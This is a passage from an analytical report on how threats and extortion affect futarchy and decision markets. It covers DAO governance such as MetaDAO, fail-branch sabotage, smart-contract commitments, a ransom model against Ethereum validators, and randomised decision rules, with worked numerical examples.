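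Most demands, however, are for things a government may lawfully do, such as changing a tariff or awarding a contract. A constitution could forbid any policy adopted under threat, but judges would have to decide whether a policy's price had risen because of a threat or because of its merits. This would give them great power over ordinary policy. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* raises this problem for the smaller organisations discussed in the next section, where reviewers who can block abusive proposals can also pass malicious ones. A threatener might also threaten the judges. Like the veto, a court that only strikes down new policies cannot help when the threatener wants the government to change nothing.

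### A refusal policy that the market can repeal

A refusal policy could also be adopted through the market. Suppose traders expect ten outsiders to win concessions one after another, which would bring welfare down to 60. A reliable refusal policy would keep the outsiders away and welfare at 100. With a 40-point lead, the policy would seem to be adopted at once under the basic rule.

Then an outsider makes a binding threat anyway, and someone proposes an exception to the refusal policy for this one case. Traders expect welfare of 96 with the exception and 94 if the nation holds firm, so the exception becomes law. The basic rule allows this because a newly approved policy overrides earlier laws that conflict with it. Hanson describes such overrides as an advantage. For example, he would let the market hand military decisions to a secret body, but ordinary speculators could still overrule the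 general military policy in any specific case where they expected a substantial gain in welfare. Speculators could therefore accept an ultimatum that a general had resolved to reject.

Traders and outsiders can both foresee this when the refusal policy is first proposed. The outsiders will go ahead with their threats and the government will make its ten exceptions, so welfare will be 60 with or without the policy. Since the policy has no clear advantage, the market may never adopt it. But if traders come to treat each refusal as protecting the next, as they might under the self-sustaining expectations described above, the market would favor refusal even without a written policy.

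A refusal policy has a better chance if repealing it takes time. Hanson's most basic rule could require a price difference to last a year before it counted as clear. Under that rule, traders could approve a faster system for everyday decisions, in which a week was enough. They could also approve a policy that kept demands made under threat out of the faster system. Since the faster system would get its authority from the basic rule, it could not remove this restriction, and anyone who wanted an exception would need a price difference that lasted a year. That would defeat a threatener whose threat would lose its force within weeks, but not a neighbour that controls a canal and can keep its threat going for as long as necessary.

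A bond would last longer. The market could approve a law that deposits money with a trustee abroad, who gives it away if the government ever concedes. Suppose that forfeiting the deposit would lower the country's welfare by 3. When a threat arrives, conceding is then worth 93 instead of 96, and refusing is worth 94, so the market refuses. The market could later repeal the law, but this would not get the money back. The bond works only if the welfare measure counts the forfeited money, which GDP would not do directly because it measures production, not gifts to foreigners. The trustee must also be unwilling to sell the government a release, and someone has to decide whether a given policy was a concession. Hanson suggests that proposals, like contracts, could name their own arbitrator.

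## Token organisations governed by markets and threats of sabotage

No country has tried futarchy, but a few online organisations now use a version of it to decide how to spend their money. Hanson first posted the idea of decision markets in 1996, and wrote in *My Best Idea* (2026) that trials had begun only in the last few years. Most of these organisations are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO keeps its funds on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and its token holders make the main decisions. The tokens trade like shares, though they often carry no legal claim on profits or assets. The token price replaces national welfare as the measure of success, so nobody has to define or measure welfare separately.

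### How a proposal passes

Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a proposal to cut the rewards that an organisation pays its users by 70 per cent. Two temporary markets open in the organisation's token, one for the proposal passing and one for it failing. A trader who deposits a dollar receives one dollar that is good only if the proposal passes and another that is good only if it fails, and deposited tokens split in the same way. As in Hanson's design, the dollars and tokens for the outcome that does not happen become worthless, so the prices in the two markets estimate what a token will be worth with and without the proposal.

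The proposal passes if P > (1 + α)F, where P and F are the average pass and fail prices over the voting period and the hurdle α serves as Hanson's "clearly higher" test. *Practical Futarchy Setup*, a discussion among blockchain researchers, gives the rule in this form. The hurdle is 3 per cent in the Blockworks example and 2 per cent in the calculations below.

The markets' decisions can be legally binding. According to the investment firm Galaxy, a limited company owns all the assets of MetaDAO, the best-known of these organisations, and the company's members have a legal duty to carry out whatever the markets decide. Software controls the accounts that hold the money. This protects investors from founders who might steal the funds, but it also prevents managers from rejecting a winning proposal because a threat produced the price.

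### MetaDAO and its imitators

MetaDAO started in November 2023 on the Solana blockchain. It governs itself through these markets and helps new projects raise money on condition that they do the same. It has hired Hanson as an adviser for 0.1 per cent of its tokens, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing*.

The last quarter of 2025 was its busiest period. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts eight organisations of this kind at the end of the quarter, up from two, with a combined market value of $219 million, about $150 million of it in MetaDAO's own token. Volume on proposals rose from $205,000 to $3.6 million, and six new projects raised $18.7 million. Investors committed $155 million to one of them, Umbra, but Blockworks' *MetaDAO* notes that Umbra chose to take only $3 million.

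The figures for 2026 are smaller. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*, from late July, put MetaDAO's market value at $108 million and its treasury at about $1.25 million. MetaDAO's revenue had fallen by almost 80 per cent in the first quarter. The data site DefiLlama showed a market value of about $44 million in the fourth quarter. A project called Umia was preparing to bring much the same design to the Ethereum and Base blockchains.

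Other organisations use the prices only as advice. In *GIP-145*, kas.eth proposed a nine-month trial to GnosisDAO, whose members approved it. Members see the estimated effect of each proposal on the token price and then vote as they like. *PIP-72*, by Velora Growth Committee and Futarchy.fi, proposed a similar trial in which a pass price at least 1 per cent higher would count as a recommendation to vote in favour.

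Hanson's best answer to threats, that few people can noticeably harm a nation, is weaker for organisations this small. An organisation worth $44 million may depend on one programmer or one trading firm, and either could plausibly move its token price by several per cent.

### A $500,000 grant worth $100,000

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* calls the resulting attack "fail-branch sabotage". In its example, the threatener is a liquidity provider, a firm that keeps money in the token's market so that others can trade without moving the price much. The firm asks for a $500,000 renewal of its grant, although its services are worth only $100,000. Traders expect the token to be worth 0.99 if the grant passes and 1.00 if it fails. With a 2 per cent hurdle, the pass price would have to exceed 1.02, so the grant fails.

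The firm then credibly threatens to withdraw its money and stop supporting the token if the proposal fails. This threat lowers the fail price to 0.965. The proposal now passes because the pass price of 0.99 exceeds the new threshold of 0.965 × 1.02 = 0.9843. The firm collects $400,000 more than its work is worth and never has to carry out the threat.

This is the numerical model from the start of the report with a hurdle added. The fail price must drop below 0.99/1.02, or about 0.971, so the firm has to make traders expect a loss of nearly 3 per cent.

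The fall in price from 1.00 to 0.99 reflects the $400,000 overpayment and some damage from the precedent. If the overpayment accounts for almost all of the fall, the organisation is worth about $40 million, and the threatened sabotage would destroy about $1.4 million. The firm could have asked for about $230,000 more, because the pass price could drop by another 0.0057 before the proposal failed.

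As with a real threat to a nation, the prices are correct, so traders cannot profit by pushing them back. They could profit in a case Galaxy recounts, where someone allegedly spent a quarter of a million dollars trying and failing to push through a MetaDAO proposal that traders thought harmful. Someone who buys a decision by supporting the pass price also loses money when the proposal passes, whereas a saboteur loses something only when it fails.

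The post calls this a failure of commitment because standard futarchy always enacts the branch with the higher price (after the hurdle), so it cannot adopt a refusal policy.

According to the post, this attack is narrower than others it describes, because the threatener must have a real means of doing damage and must not care much about its reputation. A newcomer usually lacks the means, and an established supplier usually cares about its reputation because it hopes for more business. These restraints are weaker for blockchain organisations than for ordinary companies, because a threatener may be anonymous or live in a country where the victim cannot easily sue. Withdrawing liquidity may also cost the firm much less than it costs token holders. Since a successful threat is never carried out, the firm can use it again on the next proposal. One concern in the post is that organisations which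 pay will encourage outsiders to look for new ways to hurt them.

The example is invented, and the post reports no real ultimatum of this kind. Neither Pine Analytics nor Blockworks Research mentions one in its account of MetaDAO. The nearest case is an attempted manipulation described by Galaxy, but the person responsible tried to distort the price, not to make one outcome worse. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that threats are rare, because a successful threat would look to outsiders like an ordinary grant renewal. Some decisions have given founders a motive to make threats. BTC-ECHO's *Der META-Token im Investment-Check* says that MetaDAO's markets have approved paying out treasuries and destroying tokens against the wishes of founders, and a founder in that position could threaten to stop work.

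### Whether traders would price in the precedent

A reply posted under the article argues that the problem is more theoretical than practical, because traders would mark down the pass price by much more than the amount extracted. If an outsider can take 2 per cent of the organisation once, people will expect it to happen again.

The reply quotes the economist David Friedman, who asked why a weaker party might believably refuse to pay even a small tribute to a stronger one. Paying nothing is a Schelling point, an outcome people can settle on without an agreement because it stands out from the alternatives. Once the victim has paid something, no other amount stands out, so the next demand has no natural limit. The victim therefore loses more than the tribute itself by paying, and may truthfully say it would rather fight.

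The reply's author had seen a similar case at Kleros, an organisation that settles disputes using a blockchain. Someone proposed that Kleros hire him as a developer at an above-market salary, although it had no vacancy and was cutting costs. The direct loss might have been 1 or 2 per cent, but the reply's author would have valued the token 5 to 10 per cent lower if the proposal had passed, because it would have meant that Kleros hired people for political reasons.

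A discount of that size would defeat the liquidity provider, because a pass price of 0.95 falls short of the 0.9843 the proposal needs. But the proposal could still pass if the firm has a bigger threat that pushes the fail price below 0.95/1.02, or about 0.931.

| Situation | Pass price | Fail price | Pass price needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.02 | Fails |
| Threat | 0.99 | 0.965 | 0.9843 | Passes |
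| Same threat, larger precedent discount | 0.95 | 0.965 | 0.9843 | Fails |
| Bigger threat, larger precedent discount | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.9486 | Passes |

The discount raises the harm a threatener needs from about 3 per cent to about 7 per cent. With a pass price of 0.90, at the top of the Kleros range, the threatener would need almost 12 per cent. That rules out many threateners, but not a programmer who is the only person who knows how the code works. The original pass price of 0.99 already allows for some precedent damage, so the two sides disagree about its size.

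According to the post, the effect would probably not be large, and it is unclear how one concession would cause the next. Friedman's victim gives up its only clear boundary by conceding, whereas a futarchy still has its hurdle after it has paid and applies the same test to every later proposal. Traders may learn from one extorted payment that the organisation was always vulnerable, without the payment making it more vulnerable.

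The reply's author answers that this is enough. A trader who does not know whether extortion works on the organisation will learn that it does if the proposal passes, and should value pass tokens accordingly. The post's author agrees that this can protect the organisation, but only if the weakness persists from one proposal to the next.

As an invented example, suppose the token is worth 1.00 if the organisation never gives in to extortion, and 0.90 if it always does, because the extortion would be repeated. Traders don't know which kind of organisation it is, and treat the result of this vote as the answer. They price pass tokens at 0.89, which is 0.90 less the cost of the grant, and fail tokens at 0.965, which is 1.00 less the loss from sabotage. The proposal fails by a wide margin. If the organisation has already given in several times, everyone knows it is the kind that gives in, and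 both prices start from 0.90. The pass price is still 0.89, but the fail price is now 0.865, and the proposal passes because the pass price only has to reach about 0.882. The discount therefore helps most while the organisation's record is short, and disappears once traders expect it to give in every time.

The discount also depends on traders treating the vote as evidence about the organisation. This lets a proposer profit by timing a proposal so that it passes only if good news arrives. The post suggests fixing this by carrying out some decisions at random, but that would also remove much of the protection.

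A visible success could still attract imitators. The post's author thinks the size of this effect depends on what it costs to submit a proposal. If submission is almost free, outsiders will already be trying everything that might work, and one more success changes little. A success may also prompt traders to watch more closely and the organisation to tighten its rules, so later extortion could become more or less common. The author seems right that the direction is uncertain, but underrates how much work it takes to prepare a threat. An outsider may first have to become indispensable, which can take months, and is more likely to try after seeing someone else succeed.

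A threatener who falls a little short can also make up the difference with money, and the threat can still halve the cost of buying the decision. In the third row of the table, the pass price is 0.95 and the proposal needs 0.9843. The firm could buy pass tokens at 0.9843, overpaying by about 0.034 on each. If a token is worth about a dollar, the $400,000 the firm hopes to gain would cover the overpayment on nearly 12 million tokens. Without the threat, the firm would have to support a price of 1.02, and the same money would cover fewer than 6 million.

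### Reviewers who can reject a proposal

Since prices do not solve the problem, the post suggests having human reviewers examine each proposal before trading begins and reject any that makes the fail branch worse through open or implied retaliation. They could also penalise the proposer, for instance by confiscating a deposit. The organisation would then have a policy of refusing such proposals, which trading could not override.

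The drawback is that reviewers can also pass harmful proposals of their own and block any proposal that would stop them. The author acknowledges that relying on reviewers replaces the risk of some market attacks with trust in a central group, but knows of no other defence that covers every attack in the post.

Reviewers would also have to distinguish threats from warnings. Suppose the liquidity provider loses money by staying and will leave unless it gets a grant, regardless of the effect on its reputation. Then the token was never worth 1.00 without the grant, and rejecting the proposal leaves holders with a token worth 0.965 instead of 0.99. The firm also doesn't have to mention leaving in the proposal, since a remark to a few large traders would move the price just as well.

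If reviewers reject every proposal that comes with a threat, someone who dislikes a good proposal can also get it rejected by making an anonymous threat in its favour. Like the courts in Hanson's design, reviewers who can only block proposals cannot help against a supplier who threatens to leave if the organisation hires a competitor.

MetaDAO already has some kind of trusted layer. According to one part of its disclosures to Blockworks, markets make all decisions and no individual has a privileged role. According to another part, its service company controls a shared account that can upgrade the software and has some powers over how decisions take effect. People with such powers could perhaps block an extorted payment, but this would deter a threatener only if the threatener knew in advance that they would do so. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) makes the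 related point that, in DAOs generally, a handful of people may determine the form of a futarchy decision even if token holders formally approve it.

Advisory markets do not need special reviewers. Under Velora's proposed rule, prices of 0.99 and 0.965 would show a gain of about 2.6 per cent and produce a recommendation to pay. Voters who knew about the threat could still refuse, but they might not, since each would face the same comparison as the market's traders. Galaxy also points out that outsiders have bought votes cheaply in other DAOs.

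### Contracts that make an outsider's threat credible

The liquidity provider's threat still has the weakness that Schelling and Ellsberg identified. Once the proposal has failed, withdrawing may hurt the firm, so traders might expect it to back down. The vote's outcome and the firm's money are both on the ledger, so a smart contract could in principle remove that doubt by withdrawing the money automatically if the proposal fails. Everyone can inspect the contract beforehand, so the commitment would be visible, as Schelling thought it needed to be.

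*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) formally models what such a program does, using a tree with a branch for each possible move in a game. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of their own later branches, though never all of them, before play begins. The other players see the cut and work out their best moves in the smaller tree. In one example, the first player commits to an infinitely bad result for both sides unless the second chooses an outcome worth 1 to the first player and −1 to the second, so the second player accepts the loss.

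In the report's numerical model, the threatener would rule out backing down after a refusal, and the target would concede. But if the target acted first, it could rule out conceding, and the threatener would stay away. When only one player has a contract, the result is what economists call a Stackelberg equilibrium, after a 1934 model in which a leading firm commits itself and a rival responds. If both players have contracts, the first player's contract can also react to the second's, so the first player can punish the second for binding itself in the wrong way.

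Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach observe that being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing. A futarchy has in effect moved first and chosen badly, because it has given up the option of refusing and left the threatener free to choose a contract in response.

The model assumes that players are rational and can work out the consequences of every contract. They can do this fairly quickly with two contracts and full information, but when the number of contracts is unlimited, probably no practical method can solve large cases of the general problem. An organisation that faces conditional contracts from many outsiders at once might be unable to tell which reply is best.

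The same tools can support useful cooperation. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies players who use deposits to commit to plans that depend on what the others do. Such plans can sustain outcomes that are better for everyone but would otherwise collapse because each player would gain by deviating. For example, two firms might each commit to invest only if the other does. The paper's solution concept excludes commitments judged implausible, much as game theorists exclude empty threats, so its results do not predict what an extortioner could achieve.

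### A model of extortion against Ethereum validators

Extortion works only if the target believes it will be harmed if it refuses and spared if it pays. Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators*, show that a smart contract can be more useful for making the promise to spare the target credible than for making the threat credible.

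Validators check transactions on Ethereum. Each puts up a stake of 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the system destroys part of the stake if the validator appears to cheat, a penalty called slashing. A validator has one secret key for daily work and another for withdrawing the stake. A criminal who steals only the key for daily work cannot withdraw the stake, but can misbehave in the validator's name and get the stake slashed.

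In the model, the criminal demands a ransom R by a deadline. The victim can place R in a smart contract, at a transaction cost of f. The contract pays the criminal only if the validator leaves the system without being slashed, and otherwise returns the money. Leaving is public and irreversible, and it puts the stake out of the criminal's reach. If slashing would cost the victim H, the victim will pay a ransom of at most H − f.

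Under the 2023 rules, the first part of H was 1/32 of the stake, or 1 ether. With about 500,000 validators, the formula in the model adds roughly another 0.1 ether in smaller penalties over the following 36 days. A third part increases with the number of other validators recently slashed, so the threat to each victim grows with the number of victims. If a criminal could trigger the penalty for a sixth of the total stake, each affected validator would lose a further half of its stake.

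The contract discourages the criminal from slashing a victim who has paid, because the criminal would then forfeit R. It gives much less reason to believe that the criminal would slash a victim who has not paid. Let c be the criminal's cost of slashing, minus any reward. If c is even slightly above zero, the criminal does better to walk away, and a victim who knows this should refuse to pay. Bhudia and colleagues expect c to be negative because Ethereum rewards whoever first reports misconduct, though they concede that the criminal cannot be sure of being first. They also suggest that the criminal could prove it has the key. That would show that it can slash, which was not in doubt, but not that it would choose to. A better reason to believe the threat is that the criminal may want a reputation for later extortion.

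If c is negative, the threat is a warning in the sense used earlier, because the criminal would slash even a victim known never to pay. Refusing to pay therefore cannot save a validator whose key has already been stolen. A reputation for never paying might still discourage the theft if the reward for slashing alone is too small to justify the effort.

Bhudia and colleagues also consider a contract that rules out slashing only for a fixed period. The criminal keeps the key and can demand more when the period ends. A victim that foresees this will pay less each time, because the total it is willing to pay cannot exceed H − f. The liquidity provider's grant is similar, because the firm can threaten to leave again at the next renewal. Traders who expect that should mark down the pass price. A contract binding the firm to stay for several years would make the organisation safer afterwards, but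 traders would also accept a larger payment now.

### Binding the organisation and limiting the harm

A market-run organisation could use its own contract to post a bond like the one suggested for a nation. The contract would destroy the bond if the organisation ever gave in to a threat. Unlike GDP, the token price would directly reflect that loss. In the liquidity provider's example, the bond only has to lower the pass price from 0.99 to below 0.9843, so about $230,000 would be enough for an organisation worth $40 million. A threat that lowered the fail price to 0.93 would require a bond of nearly $1.7 million, more than MetaDAO had in its treasury in July 2026. Whoever told the contract that a grant was a concession would also be a gatekeeper, though with a narrower job.

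An organisation can avoid that judgement by reducing the harm an outsider can do. Bhudia and colleagues advise large operators to keep their validators on separate systems, so that one stolen key endangers only a few. An organisation could similarly divide its business among several liquidity providers. If three firms each supplied a third, and the damage from a withdrawal were proportional, each firm acting alone could lower the fail price by only about 1.2 per cent, well below the 3 per cent the original threat needed, though the firms could still act together.

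MetaDAO has partly removed this threat, perhaps for other reasons. Pine Analytics reports that projects, starting with Umbra, have put part of the money they raise into the markets for their own tokens, and Blockworks Research found that MetaDAO was using most of its treasury the same way. An outside firm cannot threaten to withdraw money that belongs to the organisation, but the organisation's programmers can still threaten to leave.

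## Decision markets that sometimes act at random

Splitting business among several suppliers limits the harm that any one of them can threaten. A more ambitious remedy is to change the decision rule itself through randomisation, which lets chance, with known probabilities, settle part or all of a decision. Supporters of decision markets have discussed randomisation for about twenty years as a way to make prices more accurate, and it might also discourage threats.

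### What a player gains by committing to a mixture

A player who commits to a mixture of actions can do better than one who commits to a single action. In 2006 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm illustrated this with a small game. One player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
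| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If neither player can commit, the row player picks the top row, which pays 1 more whatever the column player does. The column player foresees this and picks left, so the row player gets 2. If the row player visibly commits to the bottom row, the column player picks right, so the row player gets 3.

Now suppose the row player commits to playing the top row with probability p. The column player then earns p on average from left and 2(1 − p) from right, so right is at least as good when p is at most two thirds. If the column player picks right, the row player earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p on average, which is about 3.67 when p is just below two thirds. A roughly one-in-three chance of the bottom row is enough to make the column player choose right, and the row player earns 4 the rest of the time.

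For this to work, the column player must know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the row player drew first and showed the result, the column player would play left against top and right against bottom, and the row player would average only 2.33. The row player must also follow the draw. Once the column player has chosen right, top gives the row player 4, so the row player has a reason to ignore a draw that selects bottom. This is time inconsistency again, and it's harder to police here because an outsider who sees only the final action can't tell whether a draw took place.

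The player who commits first has the advantage. If the column player commits to left before the row player can act, the row player can get at most 2. The first to commit also has the advantage in the 100/96/94 threat model, so a mixture can protect the target only if the target adopts it before any threat is made and the threatener then prefers not to make one.

### The gap between what follows a decision and what it causes

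Supporters of decision markets wanted randomisation for a different reason. A decision maker needs to know what each option would cause, but a decision market estimates what will be true if the decision maker chooses that option. The two can differ when the choice reveals information. Hanson calls the resulting error decision selection bias. *Conditional Markets*, Hanson's slides for a 2002 talk, already listed it among the potential problems of these markets.

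His standard example is a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company is equally likely to be in one of two situations. In the first, it will be worth 120 if it keeps the chief executive and 110 if it dismisses him. In the second, it will be worth 60 if it keeps him and 90 if it dismisses him. The board knows which situation the company is in and picks the option worth more, but traders do not know the situation. Averaged over both situations, the company is worth 100 if it dismisses him and 90 if it keeps him. But the board keeps him only in the first situation, so traders value the company at 120 if he stays and 90 if he goes. The prices therefore make keeping him look better by 30, although dismissal is better by 10 given what the traders know.

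*Decision Selection Bias* describes an example of this kind as a worst case and argues that the problem is rare overall. It also describes a remedy that Hanson published in 2006. The decision maker commits to rolling two dice and, if both show one, flipping a coin to decide. For each option, traders bet on what will happen if both dice show one and the coin picks that option. The coin flip doesn't reflect any private information, so in the example these bets would trade at 90 for keeping the chief executive and 100 for dismissing him. The board can still decide as it likes the other 35 times out of 36.

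Random rejection, Hanson's more recent proposal for futarchy, is less disruptive. It would block about 5 per cent of the changes that would otherwise have passed, and would never adopt a change at random. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without the change, though the estimates for adopting it could still be biased. A reader asked whether the bets would have to pay out only when the decision was random. In the chief executive example, they would. Suppose a fair coin settles a share r of decisions, but the bets cover every decision, including the board's. Traders then value the company at 120 − 30r if the chief executive stays and 90 + 10r if he goes. With r at 5 per cent, those values are 118.5 and 90.5, close to the 120 and 90 they would be without the coin. The prices would favour dismissal only if the coin settled more than three quarters of all decisions.

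### Paying experts to be honest

People who bet in a decision market can have a reason to mislead it even when no board knows more than they do. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied the rule that picks the option with the best forecast. They found in 2010 that a decision maker who consults a single expert can get the expert to reveal the best option. But when several experts update a shared forecast in turn, no way of scoring the forecasts gives them all a reason to be honest.

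In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a project manager who will hire whichever of two developers the market rates as more likely to finish on time. The market currently gives developer A a 60 per cent chance and developer B 80 per cent. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 per cent. If she says so, the manager still hires B, and her improved forecast for A earns nothing because nobody will see how A would have done. If she instead pushes B's forecast below 70 per cent, the manager hires A and pays her for correcting A's forecast. She loses nothing by lying about B, because the manager voids all bets on B. The project then has a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time instead of 80.

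Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty in every case only if each option always has some chance of being chosen. If the rule will never choose a particular option, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment scheme can make honesty the uniquely best choice for both.

If every option does have a chance, a simple scheme works. The decision maker takes any scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts in an ordinary prediction market and divides the score by the probability of the option chosen:

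payment = (1/d) × score, where d is the probability with which the rule chose that option.

Suppose the manager will hire A with probability 5 per cent and B with probability 95 per cent. The expert's score for A is multiplied by 20 if the manager hires A, and her score for B is multiplied by about 1.05 if the manager hires B. On average the multipliers cancel the probabilities, so her expected reward doesn't depend on how likely each developer is to be hired, and she gains nothing by steering the choice. This guarantee applies only to each forecast taken by itself, since an expert who will trade again later may still mislead others now and profit from their mistakes.

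If an option has a 1 per cent chance of being selected, the multiplier makes the manager pay a hundred times the ordinary score when the draw selects it. The worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues show how to choose the probabilities to fit a budget. If the worst payment before multiplying is $1,000 for either developer and the manager can afford $20,000, each developer must have at least a 5 per cent chance, so the favourite can have up to a 95 per cent chance. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) adapts such schemes to markets in tradable contracts and describes insurance that moves the financial risk to a third party.

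Insurance does not remove the loss from sometimes hiring the worse developer, so a manager has a strong reason to cancel the draw once the forecasts are in. Chen and colleagues admit that promising to go through with it is "simply not credible behavior". A blockchain organisation might find it easier to keep that promise, since its software could make the draw and carry out the result before anyone could intervene.

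For threats, the more serious limit is that Chen and colleagues assume experts care about the decision only because it affects their betting payments. A supplier that wants a grant, or a neighbouring state that wants a policy changed, has much more to gain from the decision than from any bet on a forecast. Paying such an outsider to forecast honestly would not remove its reason to threaten.

### The dispute over two coins

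Supporters and critics of futarchy disagree about whether it needs randomisation. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), argued that conditional markets can only reveal correlations. In the post's joking example, a market would give a higher chance that someone is charming if they read Dynomight's blog, even though reading it would not make anybody charming.

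Dynomight later turned the argument into a bet on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads; otherwise, it always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin, and the organiser flips the one with the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice on the information available, but traders can safely pay more for B because, if someone discovers that it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser will flip A, and bets on B will be refunded.

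Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran this as a real market and revealed B's type a day before trading closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the price of B quickly rose to about 90 per cent. However, everyone knew B's type by the close, so the final prices favoured the better coin. Dynomight answered with a version in which the bias can last until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30, settles the market immediately if it is 1, and reveals B's type if it is 2.

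Settlement and revelation are equally likely to come first. Bets on B are void only if the revelation comes first and shows tails, which happens 20.5 per cent of the time. In every 100 cases, then, bets on B stand in 79.5, and B lands heads in 59 of those. A bet on B is therefore worth about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for A. The organiser loses little by flipping B here, because the two coins are almost equally good. But by the same calculation, a bet on B would be worth as much as a bet on A even if B had only a 43 per cent chance of heads.

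In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both versions produce badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set prices but before the decision. He would avoid this by letting insiders trade and announcing when the decision will happen. If the timing is uncertain, he would hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option. The Manifold article also calls the coins an artificial case, since traders rarely know the exact odds of anything or expect a full revelation shortly before a decision. It compares the problem to gerrymandering, which is a reason to design elections carefully but not to abandon them.

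Hanson's remedies are probably enough when a board knows something traders do not. Critics reply that traders also have private information about matters unrelated to the proposal. If a market approves an expensive public project, this may be a sign that many traders expect a boom, which would make bets on approval worth more even if the project does harm. Letting the market decide doesn't remove this bias, because the market's decision is what reveals the traders' information. Randomisation would remove it, provided that bets count only when a coin flip decides, because a coin flip reveals nothing about the economy.

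### When random decisions are too rare to bet on

Such bets would very rarely pay out. Suppose a coin toss settles 1 per cent of decisions, so that each of two options has a 0.5 per cent chance of counting. If a contract sells for 5 cents less than it is worth, buying it earns a fortieth of a cent on average but ties up nearly a dollar until the decision. Over three months, a savings account paying 4 per cent a year would earn about a cent on the same dollar. To compete with the account, the contract would have to be underpriced by about $2, which is impossible for a contract that pays at most $1. The Manifold article raises the same objection to ordinary decision markets, where refunds are common but less frequent.

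Someone who bets to influence a decision has much less reason to worry about refunds. Suppose a contractor would make $1 million if the government chose its bid, and can distort the price by betting. The decision follows the price 99 per cent of the time, while the contractor's bets on its own bid count only 0.5 per cent of the time. The contractor could lose up to $198 million when those bets count and still break even on average. Informed traders who bet against it would have to tie up just as much money for a very small chance of a profit.

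One suggestion is to make the collateral for these bets cheaper. A third party could sell claims that pay a dollar only if the coin picks a particular option. At a 0.5 per cent chance, such a claim should cost about half a cent, and traders could pledge it in place of a dollar of their own. The multiplier used by Chen and colleagues would also restore the incentive, by paying two hundred times the ordinary reward when a bet counts. But they concede that, in a market for tradable contracts, their method requires variable payouts or large upfront costs. Making more of the decisions at random would also help traders, but it would lead to more bad decisions.

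### Whether a coin would discourage threats

Correcting decision selection bias removes an error in prices, but a credible threat lowers the price of refusal without causing an error, so a perfectly corrected market would still value refusal at 94. Randomisation can therefore discourage threats only by making them less profitable. The arithmetic below uses the 100/96/94 model, not any published result.

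Suppose a fair coin settles a share r of decisions and the estimates settle the rest. If the threatener binds itself to punish any refusal, the target concedes whenever the estimates decide and half the time when the coin decides. The threatener gains 4 with probability 1 − r/2 and loses 1 with probability r/2:

average payoff with a threat = 4(1 − r/2) − r/2 = 4 − 2.5r

Without a threat, the estimates favor rejecting the change, but the coin flip still leads to approval with probability r/2, which gives the threatener an expected value of 2r. Threatening gives 4 − 2.5r, which is higher as long as r is below about 0.89.

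| Share settled by coin | Threatener, with threat | Threatener, without threat | Target, with threat | Target, without threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 0.00 | 96.00 | 100.00 |
| 5% | 3.88 | 0.10 | 95.95 | 99.90 |
| 50% | 2.75 | 1.00 | 95.50 | 99.00 |
| 90% | 1.75 | 1.80 | 95.10 | 98.20 |

Making 5 per cent of decisions by coin hardly affects the threatener, and it leaves the threatened target slightly worse off than using no coin. So small a share would deter the threat only if the threatener stood to lose more than 152 by carrying it out, or 38 times what it hopes to gain.

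Flipping a coin for 90 per cent of decisions deters the threatener, but the target then approves the harmful change 45 per cent of the time without any threat, for an average loss of 1.8. A target that always follows the estimates loses 4 when someone threatens it and nothing otherwise. If all decisions had the same stakes, the coin would therefore help only if threats would otherwise affect more than 45 per cent of them. A target that reliably refused to give in to threats would lose nothing, whether or not anyone threatened it.

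These figures assume that the threatener also punishes refusals that came from the coin. If everyone can see which decisions the coin made, the threatener can instead commit to punishing only deliberate refusals. It then avoids the loss from punishing random ones, and it gets 4 − 2r by threatening, compared with 2r without a threat. The threat therefore stays profitable for any r below 1, as long as the target still compares the 96 from giving in with the 94 from a deliberate refusal.

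A betting market might not make that comparison. If bets count only when the coin decides, and the threatener leaves the coin's refusals unpunished, the price of refusing stays at 100 and the market rejects the demand. The threatener must therefore promise to punish those refusals too, which brings back the limit of 0.89. If bets cover every decision, leaving the coin's refusals unpunished makes the price unstable. Traders who expect the market to concede will value refusal at 100, because the only refusals left are the coin's, and at that price the market refuses. Traders who expect it to refuse will value refusal at about 94 when r is small, and at that price it concedes. The prices of refusing and conceding would probably settle close together near 96. To keep them there with r at 5 per cent, the market would have to concede about nineteen times in twenty. A threatener facing such a market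 would do slightly better by punishing every refusal.

Hanson's version, in which the market can reject a change at random but never adopt one at random, is somewhat better against threats. If the market randomly rejects a share s of the changes it would have accepted, a binding threat gains the threatener an average of 4(1 − s) − s, or 4 − 5s, and staying away gains it nothing. The threat is worthwhile until s reaches 80 per cent. At Hanson's 5 per cent, the average gain falls only from 4 to 3.75. The liquidity provider in the earlier example of fail-branch sabotage would have to carry out its withdrawal one time in twenty. Random rejection also sometimes blocks a good change for an outsider who wants it blocked, without any threat.

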